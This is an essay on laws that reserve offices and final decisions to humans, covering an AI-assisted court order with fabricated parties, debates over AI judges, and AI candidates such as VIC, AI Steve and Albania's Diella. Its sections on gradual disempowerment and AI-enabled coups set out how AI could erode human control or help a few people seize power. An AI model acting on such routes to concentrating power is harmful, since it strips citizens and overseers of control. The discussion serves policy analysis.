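# Laws that reserve public offices and final decisions to humans when AI can do the work

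## What it means to reserve an office or a decision to humans

A human reservation is a legal rule that only a human being may hold a certain office or make a certain decision. Most legal systems contain many such rules, though few call them that. Voters, legislators, judges and jurors have to be people, and so do licensed doctors and lawyers almost everywhere. Newer laws on automated decisions add that a person must make the final choice in some matters, or at least be able to change it. For most of legal history the requirement made no practical difference, because only humans could do the work. AI systems can now summarise case files, draft judgments and bills, and recommend which applications to grant, so the requirement now rules out an alternative. It is an open question how much influence humans keep when they hold the office but a machine does most of the work.

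### A restraining order in Mississippi

In July 2025 Henry T. Wingate, a federal trial judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and colleges. Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* that the order named as plaintiffs 11 people and organisations who had never joined the case, attributed four phrases to the law that are not in its text, and cited declarations from four people who do not appear in the record.

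In an October letter to the office that administers the federal courts, Judge Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" on a ruling, and that his chambers had then posted an early draft that had skipped the usual reviews. He did not say how much of the wording came from the tool, so we can say only that an AI helped to draft the ruling. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Wingate signed it, and that a New Jersey judge whose intern had made a similar mistake also signed the ruling in that case.

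Nobody disputes that Wingate held the office, but who made the decision is less clear. His letter blamed the mistakes on a failure to check information and denied that they affected the "core legal reasoning or the ultimate judgment on the merits". On that account, the decision was his and only the supporting material was bad. But a court's reasons are a large part of what it decides, so a judge who takes a statute's wording from an unchecked draft has left part of the decision to whoever or whatever produced that draft. The clerk and the software therefore also shaped the ruling, though neither could lawfully have signed it.

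Interim guidance that the federal courts issued that same July allows "the use of and experimentation with AI tools" and suggests that users consider whether to disclose that use, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. The problem, in Wingate's words, was "a lapse in human oversight".

Two remedies followed, one changing how rulings are drafted and the other changing who decides the case. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft independently, and his staff attach a printed copy of each cited case. In October 2026 the appeals court vacated a later injunction in the same dispute, citing the fabrications, a nonexistent case that remained in the corrected order, and what it saw as misreadings of Supreme Court precedent. It then sent the case to a different judge and, as Robinson notes, imposed no sanction. Replacing one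 human judge with another does little about drafting unless the new judge reads drafts more closely.

### Eligibility rules and decision rules

Laws reserve offices and decisions to humans in two ways. An eligibility rule sets who may hold an office or cast a vote. The US Constitution, for example, requires a member of the House of Representatives to be at least 25 years old and to have been a citizen for seven years. It does not specify that the member must be human, but the drafters plainly had only humans in mind. A decision rule requires that a human make, or be able to change, a particular decision. For example, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, gave people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it had legal or similarly significant effects on them.

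An eligibility rule is easy to enforce because anyone can check a candidate's age and citizenship, and the check needs doing only once. But the rule doesn't govern what happens after the person takes the seat. A representative who votes exactly as a chatbot recommends is still eligible. A decision rule governs the act of deciding, which makes it much harder to apply, because somebody has to establish whether the human considered the matter or just clicked a button. Wingate was eligible to issue his order under any eligibility rule. Under a decision rule, the argument would have been about what he read before he signed, and a court would have needed evidence of it.

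Both kinds of rule rest on a distinction between formal authority, which is the legal right to decide, and real authority, which is effective control over what is decided. A minister who signs whatever the department sends up has full formal authority but very little real authority. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole modeled this gap in the 1990s, and in their model much depends on who has the better information.

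The gap between formal and real authority is much older than AI. Judges have long had clerks, and ministers have had civil servants. But a clerk works for one judge, who can question the clerk in person, while a single AI model can draft for every court in a country at once, with the same blind spots in each. A law that reserves an office or a decision to a human secures that person's formal authority. Whether the person also keeps real authority depends on time, knowledge and habit, which a legislature has much less control over. Whether they should keep it is a separate dispute about what human deciders are good for.

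### The argument from gradual disempowerment

States have always needed large numbers of people to run the administration, fight, work and pay taxes, and confer legitimacy by voting. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this need has done much to keep institutions responsive. Co-author David Duvenaud told Robert Wiblin in an interview, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." On their account, people influence the systems around them explicitly, through votes and purchases, and implicitly, because a government that cannot function without its people has to stay within what they will tolerate.

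Their argument about the state runs roughly as follows.

1. AI replaces human work in government and in the economy that pays for it. Each replacement has an ordinary motive, such as cost or speed.
2. Governments then draw less of their revenue from wages and more from what AI produces. They also rely less on soldiers and police officers, who could refuse an order.
3. With that, a practical reason to keep the population educated, healthy and content falls away. The implicit hold weakens although nobody has voted to weaken it.
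4. Politicians meanwhile turn to AI for advice on what to legislate, for the drafting, and even for an account of what the law already is. On paper they stay in charge, while human judgment starts to look like a source of delay or a security risk.
5. The explicit hold weakens in its turn, because voters have less to bargain with and less grasp of what they are approving. Losses in the economy and in culture feed back into politics, until the process becomes, in the authors' view, effectively irreversible.

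No step requires a sudden jump in AI capability or a machine that seeks power, and every step could happen with all the existing laws that reserve offices and decisions to humans still in force. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes this end state, in which people keep their votes and formal authority while actual power has moved elsewhere. The mechanism it proposes is that each time an institution bypasses human judgment, it loses some of its capacity to exercise that judgment, until nobody has the expertise to contest what the machines propose. This is speculation about the middle of the century, though its first premise, that unused skills decay, is plausible.

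In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) reviewed the literature on why democracies arose and found a fair amount of support for the historical premise. Most European laws on universal suffrage came around major wars, when rulers wanted large armies and found them easier to raise if they extended political rights. Rulers also needed taxes to fight these wars, and taxpayers asked for the vote in return. Industrial employers came to depend on educated workers. He is more doubtful that fear of revolt was the main cause, since heavily armed populations are not noticeably more democratic. He looked only at transitions that rulers began or assisted, which will tend to make democracy look like a calculation by elites. He concedes that modern democracy is young and the data are limited.

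Oil states offer something closer to a test, because a government that lives on oil can fund itself without much of its people's labour. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo 2011) followed countries over long periods and found no association between growing reliance on resources and authoritarian rule. In many of its models, resources seemed to help democracy. But *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross 2014) reran the same data and found that this result holds only up to the 1970s. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil income became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democratic at more than twice the rate of those with it, and at five times the rate when only the larger producers were counted as oil states.

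They attribute the break to a change in who received the profits from oil. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept most of them. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced better terms, and the money went straight to the state. Oil began to hold back democracy once rulers could spend the profits, as one would expect from Kulveit and colleagues' argument.

However, the finding concerns autocracies that failed to democratize, while the worry about AI is largely about existing democracies. Von Knebel does cite work suggesting that oil-based economies are more likely to slide back into authoritarianism, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Taking away voting rights that people already have may be much harder than preventing people from winning them in the first place.

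### Objections

Tom Davidson offers the most direct challenge in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes he labels very rough. He grants that ordinary citizens could lose their leverage once states no longer need their work, but he doubts that the people at the top would lose theirs. He argues that if AI systems do what their users intend, they will truthfully warn presidents and company heads who are losing power, and that these leaders are few enough to agree to stop it. The likely result is then extreme concentration of power in human hands. He guesses that all humans losing control despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either such concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

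Defenders of the argument answer that formal power does not reliably become real power. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has no say in how much. The example is weaker than it looks, because English kings lost their powers through conflict, not gradual drift. One was executed and another deposed before their successors gave way. A better reply is that the outcome depends on whom a government's AI serves. If it serves the institution, the people in office may end up approving whatever the institution's systems produce. If it serves the office-holder personally, the republic has a different problem, because its president gains something close to a private civil service.

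This disagreement affects which laws a country needs to reserve power to humans. If Davidson is right, the law can keep power with the humans who hold office. The pressing question is then who they are, so the rules on voting and eligibility matter most. If he is wrong, a country could have impeccable elections and still have officials who decide very little, so it would need enforceable rules reserving decisions to humans.

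He also objects that handing decisions to a well-aligned AI might be an improvement, given how selfish and incompetent people can be, and that a slow process leaves time to respond with better knowledge than anyone has today. The second objection is reasonable, but it assumes that somebody notices and still has the means to act, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that people will lose those means.

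In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the gradual scenarios portray a society in which every feedback loop makes things worse and people look on passively. People have resisted much more than that in the past. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines two decades later, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. Jedlička also expects the EU, China and the United States to diverge because their institutions differ, which makes a single worldwide slide improbable.

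This criticism of the forecast seems right, though less comforting than it first sounds. Laws that reserve offices or decisions to humans are themselves a kind of resistance, and the scenarios probably underrate how readily legislatures will pass them. But by Jedlička's own account, the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived. And while some jurisdictions will keep their human requirements when others drop them, a business or litigant who dislikes a requirement may be able to go elsewhere.

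### How a reservation can fail

A law that reserves a decision to humans can lose its substance even when a human judge still holds the office and signs the rulings. The simplest way this happens is rubber-stamping, where the human approves a recommendation without independently judging its merits. From outside, the result looks the same as careful agreement, because an official who accepts nearly everything the system proposes may be lazy or may have a very good system.

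A reservation can also fail because people take the matter elsewhere. A law that only humans may sit as judges binds the courts, but not necessarily private arbitrators or the complaints procedure of an online marketplace. If people take their disputes there, the law gradually covers fewer of them, even though every judge is still human and nobody has broken or changed the law. The shift would show up in the courts' caseloads.

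The legislature may also relax the law. If one state lets an AI system do work that its neighbour reserves to licensed professionals, firms and customers may take their business there, which puts pressure on the neighbour to allow it too. This failure at least happens in public, through a bill and a vote, so opponents know when to object.

Each of the three can contribute to the others. Once officials have spent some years signing whatever the system recommends, it becomes hard to justify paying or waiting for their signatures, and a proposal to drop the human requirement will look like removing a formality.

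## Why require a human, and the case against it

A legislature needs to know what the human is there to do before it decides whether to keep a human requirement. Many governments have endorsed the requirement without settling that question. *The right to human decision*, a 2026 conference paper, lists the African Union, Canada, China, the EU, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among the authorities that want humans to have the last word on important automated decisions. Such authorities govern most of the world's population. But *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq 2020) found that no jurisdiction had defined the right precisely or justified it clearly.

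Some of the supporters' arguments require only a person who can be blamed, removed or punished when a decision goes wrong, while others require a person who thinks the matter through. A judge who signs a decision without reading it can still take the blame for it, but has not heard anyone or shown anyone mercy.

### Accountability

Anyone who holds public power should have something to lose by abusing it. Voters can remove a politician, a disciplinary body can strike off a doctor, and a court can send a corrupt judge to prison. Software has no career or liberty to lose, so a human has to hold the post. Pope Leo XIV (2026) made a related point in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an address to AI scientists at the Vatican on 30 October. He said proposals to give AI systems rights or legal personhood risk obscuring human responsibility and leaving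 people who suffer harm to confront an entity without a face.

However, a law can hold someone accountable for decisions they did not make. It could make the minister who bought the system, or the company that built it, liable for its errors without requiring an official to review individual cases. Human office-holders sometimes face little accountability too. The appeals court that took the Mississippi case away from Judge Wingate imposed no sanction, and federal judges serve for life. Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, suggests replacing AI judges every three years with whichever version then performs best, which is a stricter check than any life-tenured judge faces.

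Defenders can reply that personal blame gives an official a reason to check the work, and that a minister far above the case has much less reason to check any one file. That seems right, but the reason is of little use without time to check. Tech Policy Press' *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* points out that Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation comes with no guidance on how to judge the quality of a human review. If a reviewer has two minutes for each file, the rule mainly settles who gets blamed for the machine's mistakes, which is all that accountability strictly requires.

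### Role-reversibility

Many people defend human judges by arguing that humans catch errors that machines miss. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) expect this defence to weaken as the technology improves. They offer another, which they call role-reversibility, that would hold even if machines judged better than people.

1. Citizens of a democracy govern themselves as equals, so the people who judge should be open to judgment in their turn.
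2. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft could stand trial for theft next year, and knows it. The verdict then carries a sense of "there but for the grace of god".
3. A machine cannot stand trial or go to prison.
4. A machine should therefore not judge people, however accurate it is.

Their main example is the criminal jury, although they concede that juries did not arise for this reason. They also accept the odd consequence that a legal system will be ready for robot jurors once it has robot defendants.

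Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, answers that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves other ends, which AI judges might achieve in another way. Suppose we want judges to live under the law so that they do not make it harsher than they could bear themselves. If we could test an AI judge for harshness and correct it, we might get the same protection even though the law does not apply to it. Human courts don't always meet the ideal either. An immigration judge who is a citizen, for example, does not face deportation.

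In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) insist that the reason for requiring a human is one of principle and holds even if machines become superior by every utilitarian measure. The dispute is then over whether judgment by one's equals is valuable in itself. Many people will feel that it is when a jury decides on a prison term, but far fewer will when an office decides on a parking permit. Where the argument does apply, a human signature on a machine's decision is not enough, because a juror who repeats a machine's verdict has not put themselves in the defendant's place, even though they could be prosecuted too.

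### Dignity and the right to be heard

A person who stands to lose their home or their liberty has a claim to explain their side to someone who can understand it. Such a hearing sometimes changes the result. Huq retells a case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, in which Catherine Taylor of Arkansas lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. No one found the mistake until a conscientious official looked into it. Supporters say that even a hearing that changes nothing treats the person as someone whose account matters.

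Huq thinks one applicant rescued by human review is a poor guide to whether review works, because the same reviewers may introduce new mistakes in other people's cases, and the mix of errors across the whole system is what matters. He also denies that human attention is reliably respectful. In a crowded welfare office or criminal court, a powerful stranger may air people's failings in public and then rank them in a few minutes. The stranger may also simply dislike them, so some people would find an impersonal machine less humiliating.

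Supporters of a human requirement can reply that Huq chose an overworked official for his comparison, and that the remedy for a rushed hearing is a longer one. But governments rarely pay for longer hearings. Part of the case for requiring a human has also weakened since Huq wrote in 2020, when people naturally pictured an automated decision as a score that nobody could argue with. An AI system can now take a claimant's evidence, ask follow-up questions and respond to each point. Supporters can still argue that people want a human listener, but Huq suspects this wish is little more than an aesthetic preference that our children may not share.

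A related complaint is that machines judge people by statistics about others like them. Huq takes this more seriously and borrows an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes it is blue now because it usually is, while a friend walks past and sees that it is. Both beliefs are reasonable, but only the friend's would have been different if the screen had been another colour. Punishment based on evidence like the owner's cannot deter anyone, because it falls on people whatever they did. This is a good reason not to base findings of guilt on statistics alone, but a weaker reason to exclude machines, since they can examine individual evidence and humans may also rely on stereotypes.

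The public may also not accept AI judges. In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can’t Replace Them (Yet)*, Lat mentions research suggesting that people see human judges as fairer than AI judges, a difference called the human-AI fairness gap. Such perceptions may affect behaviour. The psychologist Tom Tyler and others have linked a fair hearing to greater willingness to obey the law afterwards, though later researchers have challenged the evidence. Volokh favours AI judges in principle, but grants that the public's refusal to accept a kind of judging as legitimate may be reason enough to reject it, even if the refusal is irrational.

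But the argument from public opinion holds only while people prefer human decisions, and The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* predicts that this preference may in time give way to calls for decisions by AI. The claim to a human listener might still hold, but it would then rest on dignity alone. Whether or not opinion changes, the claim requires a human who listens, so a reviewer who sees only a recommendation does not satisfy it.

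### Mercy and discretion

Mercy means giving someone less punishment than they deserve. No rule can fully specify when to grant it, because anyone who met the rule's conditions would be entitled to the lighter sentence, and it would no longer be mercy. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez conclude that mercy is impossible to automate even in principle. They also think a humane legal system depends on mercy, so some judging has to stay with humans. By his university's account, Brennan-Marquez later put the point more cautiously in a February lecture. UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes mercy as "far harder to automate" than justice.

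Discretion allows judges to be cruel as well as merciful. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that the federal sentencing guidelines, which Huq describes as a very elementary algorithm, no longer bound judges. Sentencing differences between judges then grew sharply and in some places almost doubled. One study he cites found that being assigned a harsh judge could add six months to a defendant's sentence. Some studies found that racial disparities also widened. *Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram, 2022) argues more generally that if freedom and equality mean that nobody is at another person's mercy, then replacing officials' discretion with automated rules makes people freer and more equal.

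Huq adds that mercy is a strange basis for a right, since by definition nobody is entitled to it. This objection works against an individual's claim, but not against the institutional argument. A legal system may have good reason to keep people who can show mercy, just as it keeps a power of pardon even though no prisoner can demand one. Juries that acquit against the law serve a similar purpose. But mercy doesn't require a human at every stage, because a person could grant a pardon after a machine had passed sentence.

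The sentencing evidence is harder to answer. It suggests that officials should have only narrow discretion, perhaps only to make an outcome more lenient, though even then some groups may receive more leniency than others. Mercy requires thinking about the particular person, so an official who only takes responsibility for the sentence cannot show mercy.

### Officials who can refuse

Human officials can also refuse to carry out an order. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson and co-authors, argues that heads of state, military officials or the leaders of frontier AI projects could use AI to seize power, even in established democracies. Today even a dictator needs soldiers to apply force and civil servants to run the government, so an order fails if enough of them refuse it. AI systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers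 would make many of those people unnecessary. A law that reserves their posts to humans would preserve the chance that the people in them refuse.

One objection is that soldiers and officials usually obey, which is how many past coups succeeded. An elected government may also object that refusal can block lawful reforms just as well. And developers could train an AI to refuse unlawful orders, which it might do more dependably than a frightened conscript. But whoever controls the training could remove that refusal from every copy at once, whereas a plotter who needs human officers has to win them over separately, and any of them may reveal the plot. This seems a strong reason to keep humans in armies and police forces, but only a weak one for offices that grant building permits.

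Huq rejects a general right to a human decision, but he comes close to accepting that a human should sometimes be required as a restraint on the state. Machine decisions make it easier for a state to use its power, so requiring a human slows the state down. He writes that if keeping people involved in drone strikes led to fewer strikes without much harm to the war effort, one could plausibly speak of an obligation to keep them involved.

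In October, Pope Leo XIV said that "certain decisions must never be delegated", according to the English text quoted in Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*. For decisions about life, freedom and the use of force, he then set a standard of "effective, informed and responsible human oversight". This is weaker than a ban on delegating, since a machine could decide while a human oversees it. He was stricter about lethal autonomous weapons, urging the states due to meet in Geneva in November to take concrete steps towards banning them.

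Unlike the other arguments, the argument that humans can refuse orders depends on how many humans there are. One general who commands ten thousand drones can take the blame for all of them, but a coup would then need only one person's consent. Officials have to understand what they are carrying out well enough to recognise an order they should refuse, even if they don't deliberate over every routine one. Years of approving things unread would prepare them poorly to do this.

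### Volokh's case for judging the output

Volokh would set most of these arguments aside and ask only whether an AI judge's decisions are good. His test is named after John Henry, the railway worker in American folklore who raced a steam drill. A program competes with, say, ten average performers on ten tasks, and ten experts grade the results without knowing which are the program's. It passes if it does at least as well as the average human. An AI candidate for the Supreme Court would have to match experienced appellate judges, but it wouldn't have to be perfect, because human judges also make mistakes.

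The experts would grade legal reasoning on how persuasive it is. Volokh argues that software able to write winning briefs could write the best opinion for each possible result and then pick the most persuasive. The software would start as a judge's assistant. If judges almost never had to revise its drafts and it passed the blind test, the state could make it a judge, much as a law firm stops reviewing an associate's work after making them a partner. He expects this to require constitutional amendments in the United States and takes the danger of hacking seriously.

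Volokh has answers to most of the arguments for a human. An AI cannot be bound by an oath, but he sees an oath as only a means of getting impartial decisions. It cannot be sincere about its reasons, but people often don't know why they believed one witness over another. It cannot feel compassion, but Volokh cares more about whether the judgments are compassionate than whether the judge is, and a panel could grade opinions for compassion too. Prejudice would be easier to test for than it is now, because an examiner could give the program the same case twice, changing only the defendant's race, and have it forget the first version before it sees the second, which no human judge can do. For the most contested questions, such as abortion, he would allow an all-human council to review the AI's rulings.

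Volokh's argument was a thought experiment when he wrote it, but AI systems now draft judgments, so the objections have become more practical. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that an AI could predict a good judge's rulings accurately and still be an undesirable judge, because its predictions would come from correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. A litigant is owed a decision that rests on legal reasons. Volokh would reply that the origin of a sound opinion does not matter. That reply is easier to accept when the opinion covers everything relevant than when the next case depends on something no one has yet put into words.

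A more serious difficulty is that selecting a program for persuasiveness will make it persuasive, whether or not it is right. Volokh would check its answers to questions of fact against cases where the truth is known, but questions of law have no comparable set of known answers. The promotion rule has a similar weakness, since judges may leave drafts unrevised because they have stopped reading them. The blind test guards against this only while the graders are careful and know the law well. Volokh admits in a footnote that reliance on AI judges may leave far fewer people with that knowledge, though he expects scholars and activists to maintain theirs.

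The graders' values may also shift. A panel used to consistent machine rulings might give merciful decisions low grades. *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (Re and Solow-Niederman, 2019) predicts that AI adjudication will change what lawyers and the public value in a court, especially in criminal cases and appeals, where discretionary moral judgment has mattered most.

### Errors and delay

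Keeping a human decider can harm the people it is meant to protect. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a machine-learning tool that located defective water pipes. The human decision-makers who replaced it found defective pipes at a far lower rate. Huq, who mentions the case, also cites research on domestic violence arraignments, which estimated that machine-led release decisions could cut the share of repeat offenders among those released from 20% to 10%. Others dispute that anyone can predict whether a particular person will be violent.

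Human review may not fix a machine's errors, because people introduce errors as well as remove them. In several studies, human overrides made risk predictions less accurate. Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right, enforceable in court, to a well-calibrated machine decision. He limits this proposal to decisions that officials make in large numbers and with enough past data to predict from, such as those on welfare claims and bail. This excludes many matters that now go to trial.

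Huq's argument about accuracy is persuasive within those limits. It is strongest where later events show whether a prediction was right, as when someone on bail reoffends or a crew digs up a pipe, and weaker for questions that no later event can settle, such as whether a sentence was too long for the crime. Solove and Matsumi's *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2023) similarly objects to inferring from human failings that machines would do better, because decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations. Huq is also assessing a right that individuals would have to invoke, and he doubts that scattered individuals could use it to restrain a powerful state. A rule requiring human army officers applies without anyone invoking it, so his criticism does little to weaken the argument from refusal.

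Requiring a human to decide also causes delay. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to cut the time for a ruling on unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes. An AI tool reads the hearing transcript and the evidence, and recommends whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. A human referee reviews the recommendation and signs it if they agree. If they disagree, they revise it, and the state agency investigates the discrepancy.

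The plan provides accountability, because a named referee signs every ruling. It also provides role-reversibility in form, since the referee could lose their own job and have to file a claim, but five minutes gives them little time to imagine that. The claimant gets a hearing, though the referee who signs may know of it only from a transcript and a machine's analysis. The plan weakens refusal most, because a referee who agrees with the machine can move on to the next file, while one who disagrees has more writing to do and triggers an investigation. A claimant with rent due might still reasonably prefer a five-minute review.

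## Rules on who may vote, stand for office or sit on a board

Most eligibility rules, like the one for the US House of Representatives, never mention human beings. Neither do Albania's, which a court recently had to consider in a case about a machine. Article 45 of the constitution, quoted by ElectionAccess, gives every citizen aged 18 or over the right to elect and to be elected. The president must be a citizen by birth, at least 40 years old, and resident in the country for the past ten years, according to the text on Constitute Project. The law on the Constitutional Court, which Legislationline reproduces, requires a judge to be a citizen with "full capacity to act". The drafters had children, foreigners and people who cannot manage their own affairs in mind, but no software meets these conditions either.

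Rules on age, citizenship and residence, like the oath that many offices require, assume a person with a date of birth, a country, a home and a conscience. They exclude AI only as long as nobody stretches those terms. In 2017 Saudi Arabia announced that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen. This was a publicity exercise, but it shows that a government can grant citizenship as it likes. Age can be stretched too, since a program first run in 2008 is now 18 if its age is counted from that first run.

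Some laws explicitly require a "natural person", the legal term for a human being, as opposed to a legal person such as a company. The phrase appears mainly in rules for posts that companies might otherwise have taken.

### VIC, a chatbot for mayor

In 2024 Victor Miller, a resident of Cheyenne, Wyoming, tried to enter a chatbot in the race for mayor. He had built it on OpenAI's technology and named it VIC, for Virtual Integrated Citizen. The Powell Tribune reported that Wyoming lets only registered voters run for local office. Miller was registered, but he had put VIC's name on the form.

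County clerk Debra Lee (2024) replied that no AI candidate was running in Laramie County. Miller had filed in person, so he was the candidate. The eligibility rule settled that question, leaving only the name on the ballot in dispute. State law may allow a ballot to carry the name by which a candidate is generally known, but Miller was not generally known as VIC.

Miller had meanwhile promised voters that he would be only a "meat avatar" for the chatbot (Thier, 2024, *The rise and fall of America's AI mayoral candidate*). VIC would make the political decisions, while Miller would go to ribbon-cuttings and, according to StateScoop's *Cheyenne, Wyoming, elects human mayor*, sign the paperwork that made its policies official. The rule that only registered voters may run did not stop him from seeking a mayor's formal authority while pledging to let VIC make the decisions. But the pledge was not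 binding. If elected, he could have ignored VIC from his first day in office, and anyone who had voted for the chatbot would have had to wait until the next election to vote against him.

OpenAI shut down the tools of two AI political candidates that June, as CNN's *Mayor AI?* (2024) reported. A mayor who relies on a hosted model depends on an unelected supplier that can change or withdraw it in the middle of a term. This dependence did not matter in Cheyenne because Miller and VIC lost, with 327 of the 11,036 votes cast for mayor, about 3%.

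### AI Steve

The British businessman Steve Endacott stood for Parliament in Brighton Pavilion that July under the name AI Steve. The Wyoming clerk had refused to list a chatbot, but UK Parliament's *Election for the constituency of Brighton Pavilion on 4 July 2024* lists the candidate as "AI, Steve", with AI as the surname. As in the Wyoming case, an AI could not legally have held the office. A member of Parliament must be an adult citizen of Britain, Ireland or a qualifying Commonwealth country, so Endacott himself would have taken the seat if he had won.

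The candidate behind AI Steve lived in Rochdale, some 200 miles from Brighton. In his candidate statement on Who Can I Vote For?'s *AI Steve*, he said he would "physically" attend Parliament and vote as guided by the feedback that AI Steve gathered from constituents. In principle the people of Brighton would decide, but much would have depended on how the system worded its questions and how it reduced thousands of conversations to a yes or a no. A human pollster has the same power, but voters can at least ask a second pollster to check the first.

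AI Steve came last of eight candidates, with 179 votes. Neither defeat is good evidence of what voters think of AI, since independents with a novelty platform nearly always lose.

### Diella, Albania's AI minister

Albania's government gave an AI program the title of minister. The program, Diella, began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the state's online services portal. In September 2025, the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented it with his new cabinet and promised public tenders that would be "100% incorruptible". Its selling point was that it would leave officials less discretion over who won a contract, according to Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026).

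In Albania, the AI system Diella had a minister's title, but Prime Minister Edi Rama had legal responsibility for it. President Bajram Begaj's decree of 12 September appointed Rama as prime minister and gave him responsibility for the "creation and functioning" of the virtual minister, in the wording quoted by the Manila Bulletin (2025). The president's office explained that it had appointed only Rama and had assigned him a specific function, according to Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the 'Virtual Minister' Be Carried Out?*. Diella was not on the cabinet list that followed three days later, as DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports. However, the law firm McCarthy Tétrault cites a page on the prime minister's website headed "Diella: Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence".

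Opponents said that a minister has to be a person. Albania's constitution allows anyone who could be elected to parliament to become a minister, and only citizens aged 18 or over can be elected. The legal expert Sokol Hazizaj told DW that the office is inseparable from a physical person who answers to citizens. The government replied with a speech by the avatar, which Rama had played on the screens in parliament while opposition members shouted and banged their desks. The avatar said that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood", in the translation given by Semini (2025) in *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament*. The government was exploiting the wording, which does only imply that a minister must be human.

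Thirty-nine opposition lawmakers asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the relevant parts of the decrees. They argued that the president had no basis in the constitution or in law for creating a new ministerial structure and assigning powers. On 8 October 2026 a majority of the court rejected the request. Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reports that the court found no ground on which it could review the decrees. The disputed provisions laid down no general rule, the lawmakers lacked standing to bring a dispute between branches of the state, and there was no office-holder whose eligibility the court could examine.

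The court published its full reasons on 9 November. According to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), it held that the rules on who may be a minister do not apply to the virtual minister, Diella, because Diella is an AI program and not a natural person with legal capacity. The court treated Diella as a tool for processing data in public procurement. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck down the provisions as unconstitutional.

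The majority's reasoning is coherent but has an odd effect. The program's lack of legal personality exempted it from the rule that would have kept it out of the cabinet, though one might expect that lack to be a bar in itself. A court could have heard a challenge to a foreigner or a 17-year-old whom the president had appointed as minister, but not to software that had a minister's title and no appointment.

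The court did hold, however, that using AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers. If an official ever awards a contract simply because of Diella's output, a losing bidder could plausibly cite that holding.

Formally, Rama answers for what Diella does. He has also denied that it decides anything, and Euronews Albania's *Rama Clarifies the Role of Virtual Minister Diella* quotes him: "Diella does not make decisions — we decide for her!" This is the right answer constitutionally, but it is hard to reconcile with the promise of incorruptible tenders. Officials who still choose the winners have kept the discretion that Diella was supposed to take from them, and any real limit on their choice would give the program a share in the decision.

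Diella, Albania's virtual minister, was still a chatbot in February 2026, according to *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026). In August the government had not yet fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders, according to *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (IntelliNews, 2026). The actor Anila Bisha, whose face and voice the avatar uses, is suing the government and Prime Minister Edi Rama. She says she agreed only to a one-year contract for the chatbot and never to the use of her face and voice for a minister. The government calls the claim baseless.

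The investigation in IntelliNews' headline concerns the state agency that built Diella. Prosecutors have charged its director and deputy director with breaking procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation. They had not indicted anyone by August, and Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders. But whoever builds and maintains a procurement system can influence what it recommends, as OpenAI could have influenced a mayor of Cheyenne. The constitution's conditions for ministers do not apply to those people.

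### Companies that already vote

Some non-human entities had a vote before AI existed. In the City of London, the financial district with its own local authority, businesses take part in council elections. Parliament abolished the business vote everywhere else in Britain in 1969, then widened it in the City with the City of London (Ward Elections) Act 2002. A firm with fewer than ten workers appoints one voter. Larger firms appoint one for every five workers up to 50, and one more for each further 50. A bank with 550 workers therefore appoints 20 voters.

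Each of the bank's 20 voters is a human who casts a secret ballot and may vote against the bank's wishes. Critics object to how the voters are chosen, because management picks them and may pass over the cleaners. Business voters also outnumber the City of London's residents.

Some Delaware towns, such as Fenwick Island, let companies and trusts that own property there vote in municipal elections. A human casts the ballot on the owner's behalf. In 2018, a property manager who controlled 31 companies cast 31 votes in a referendum on municipal borrowing in Newark, Delaware. The extra votes did not change the result, but the city moved to end voting by companies.

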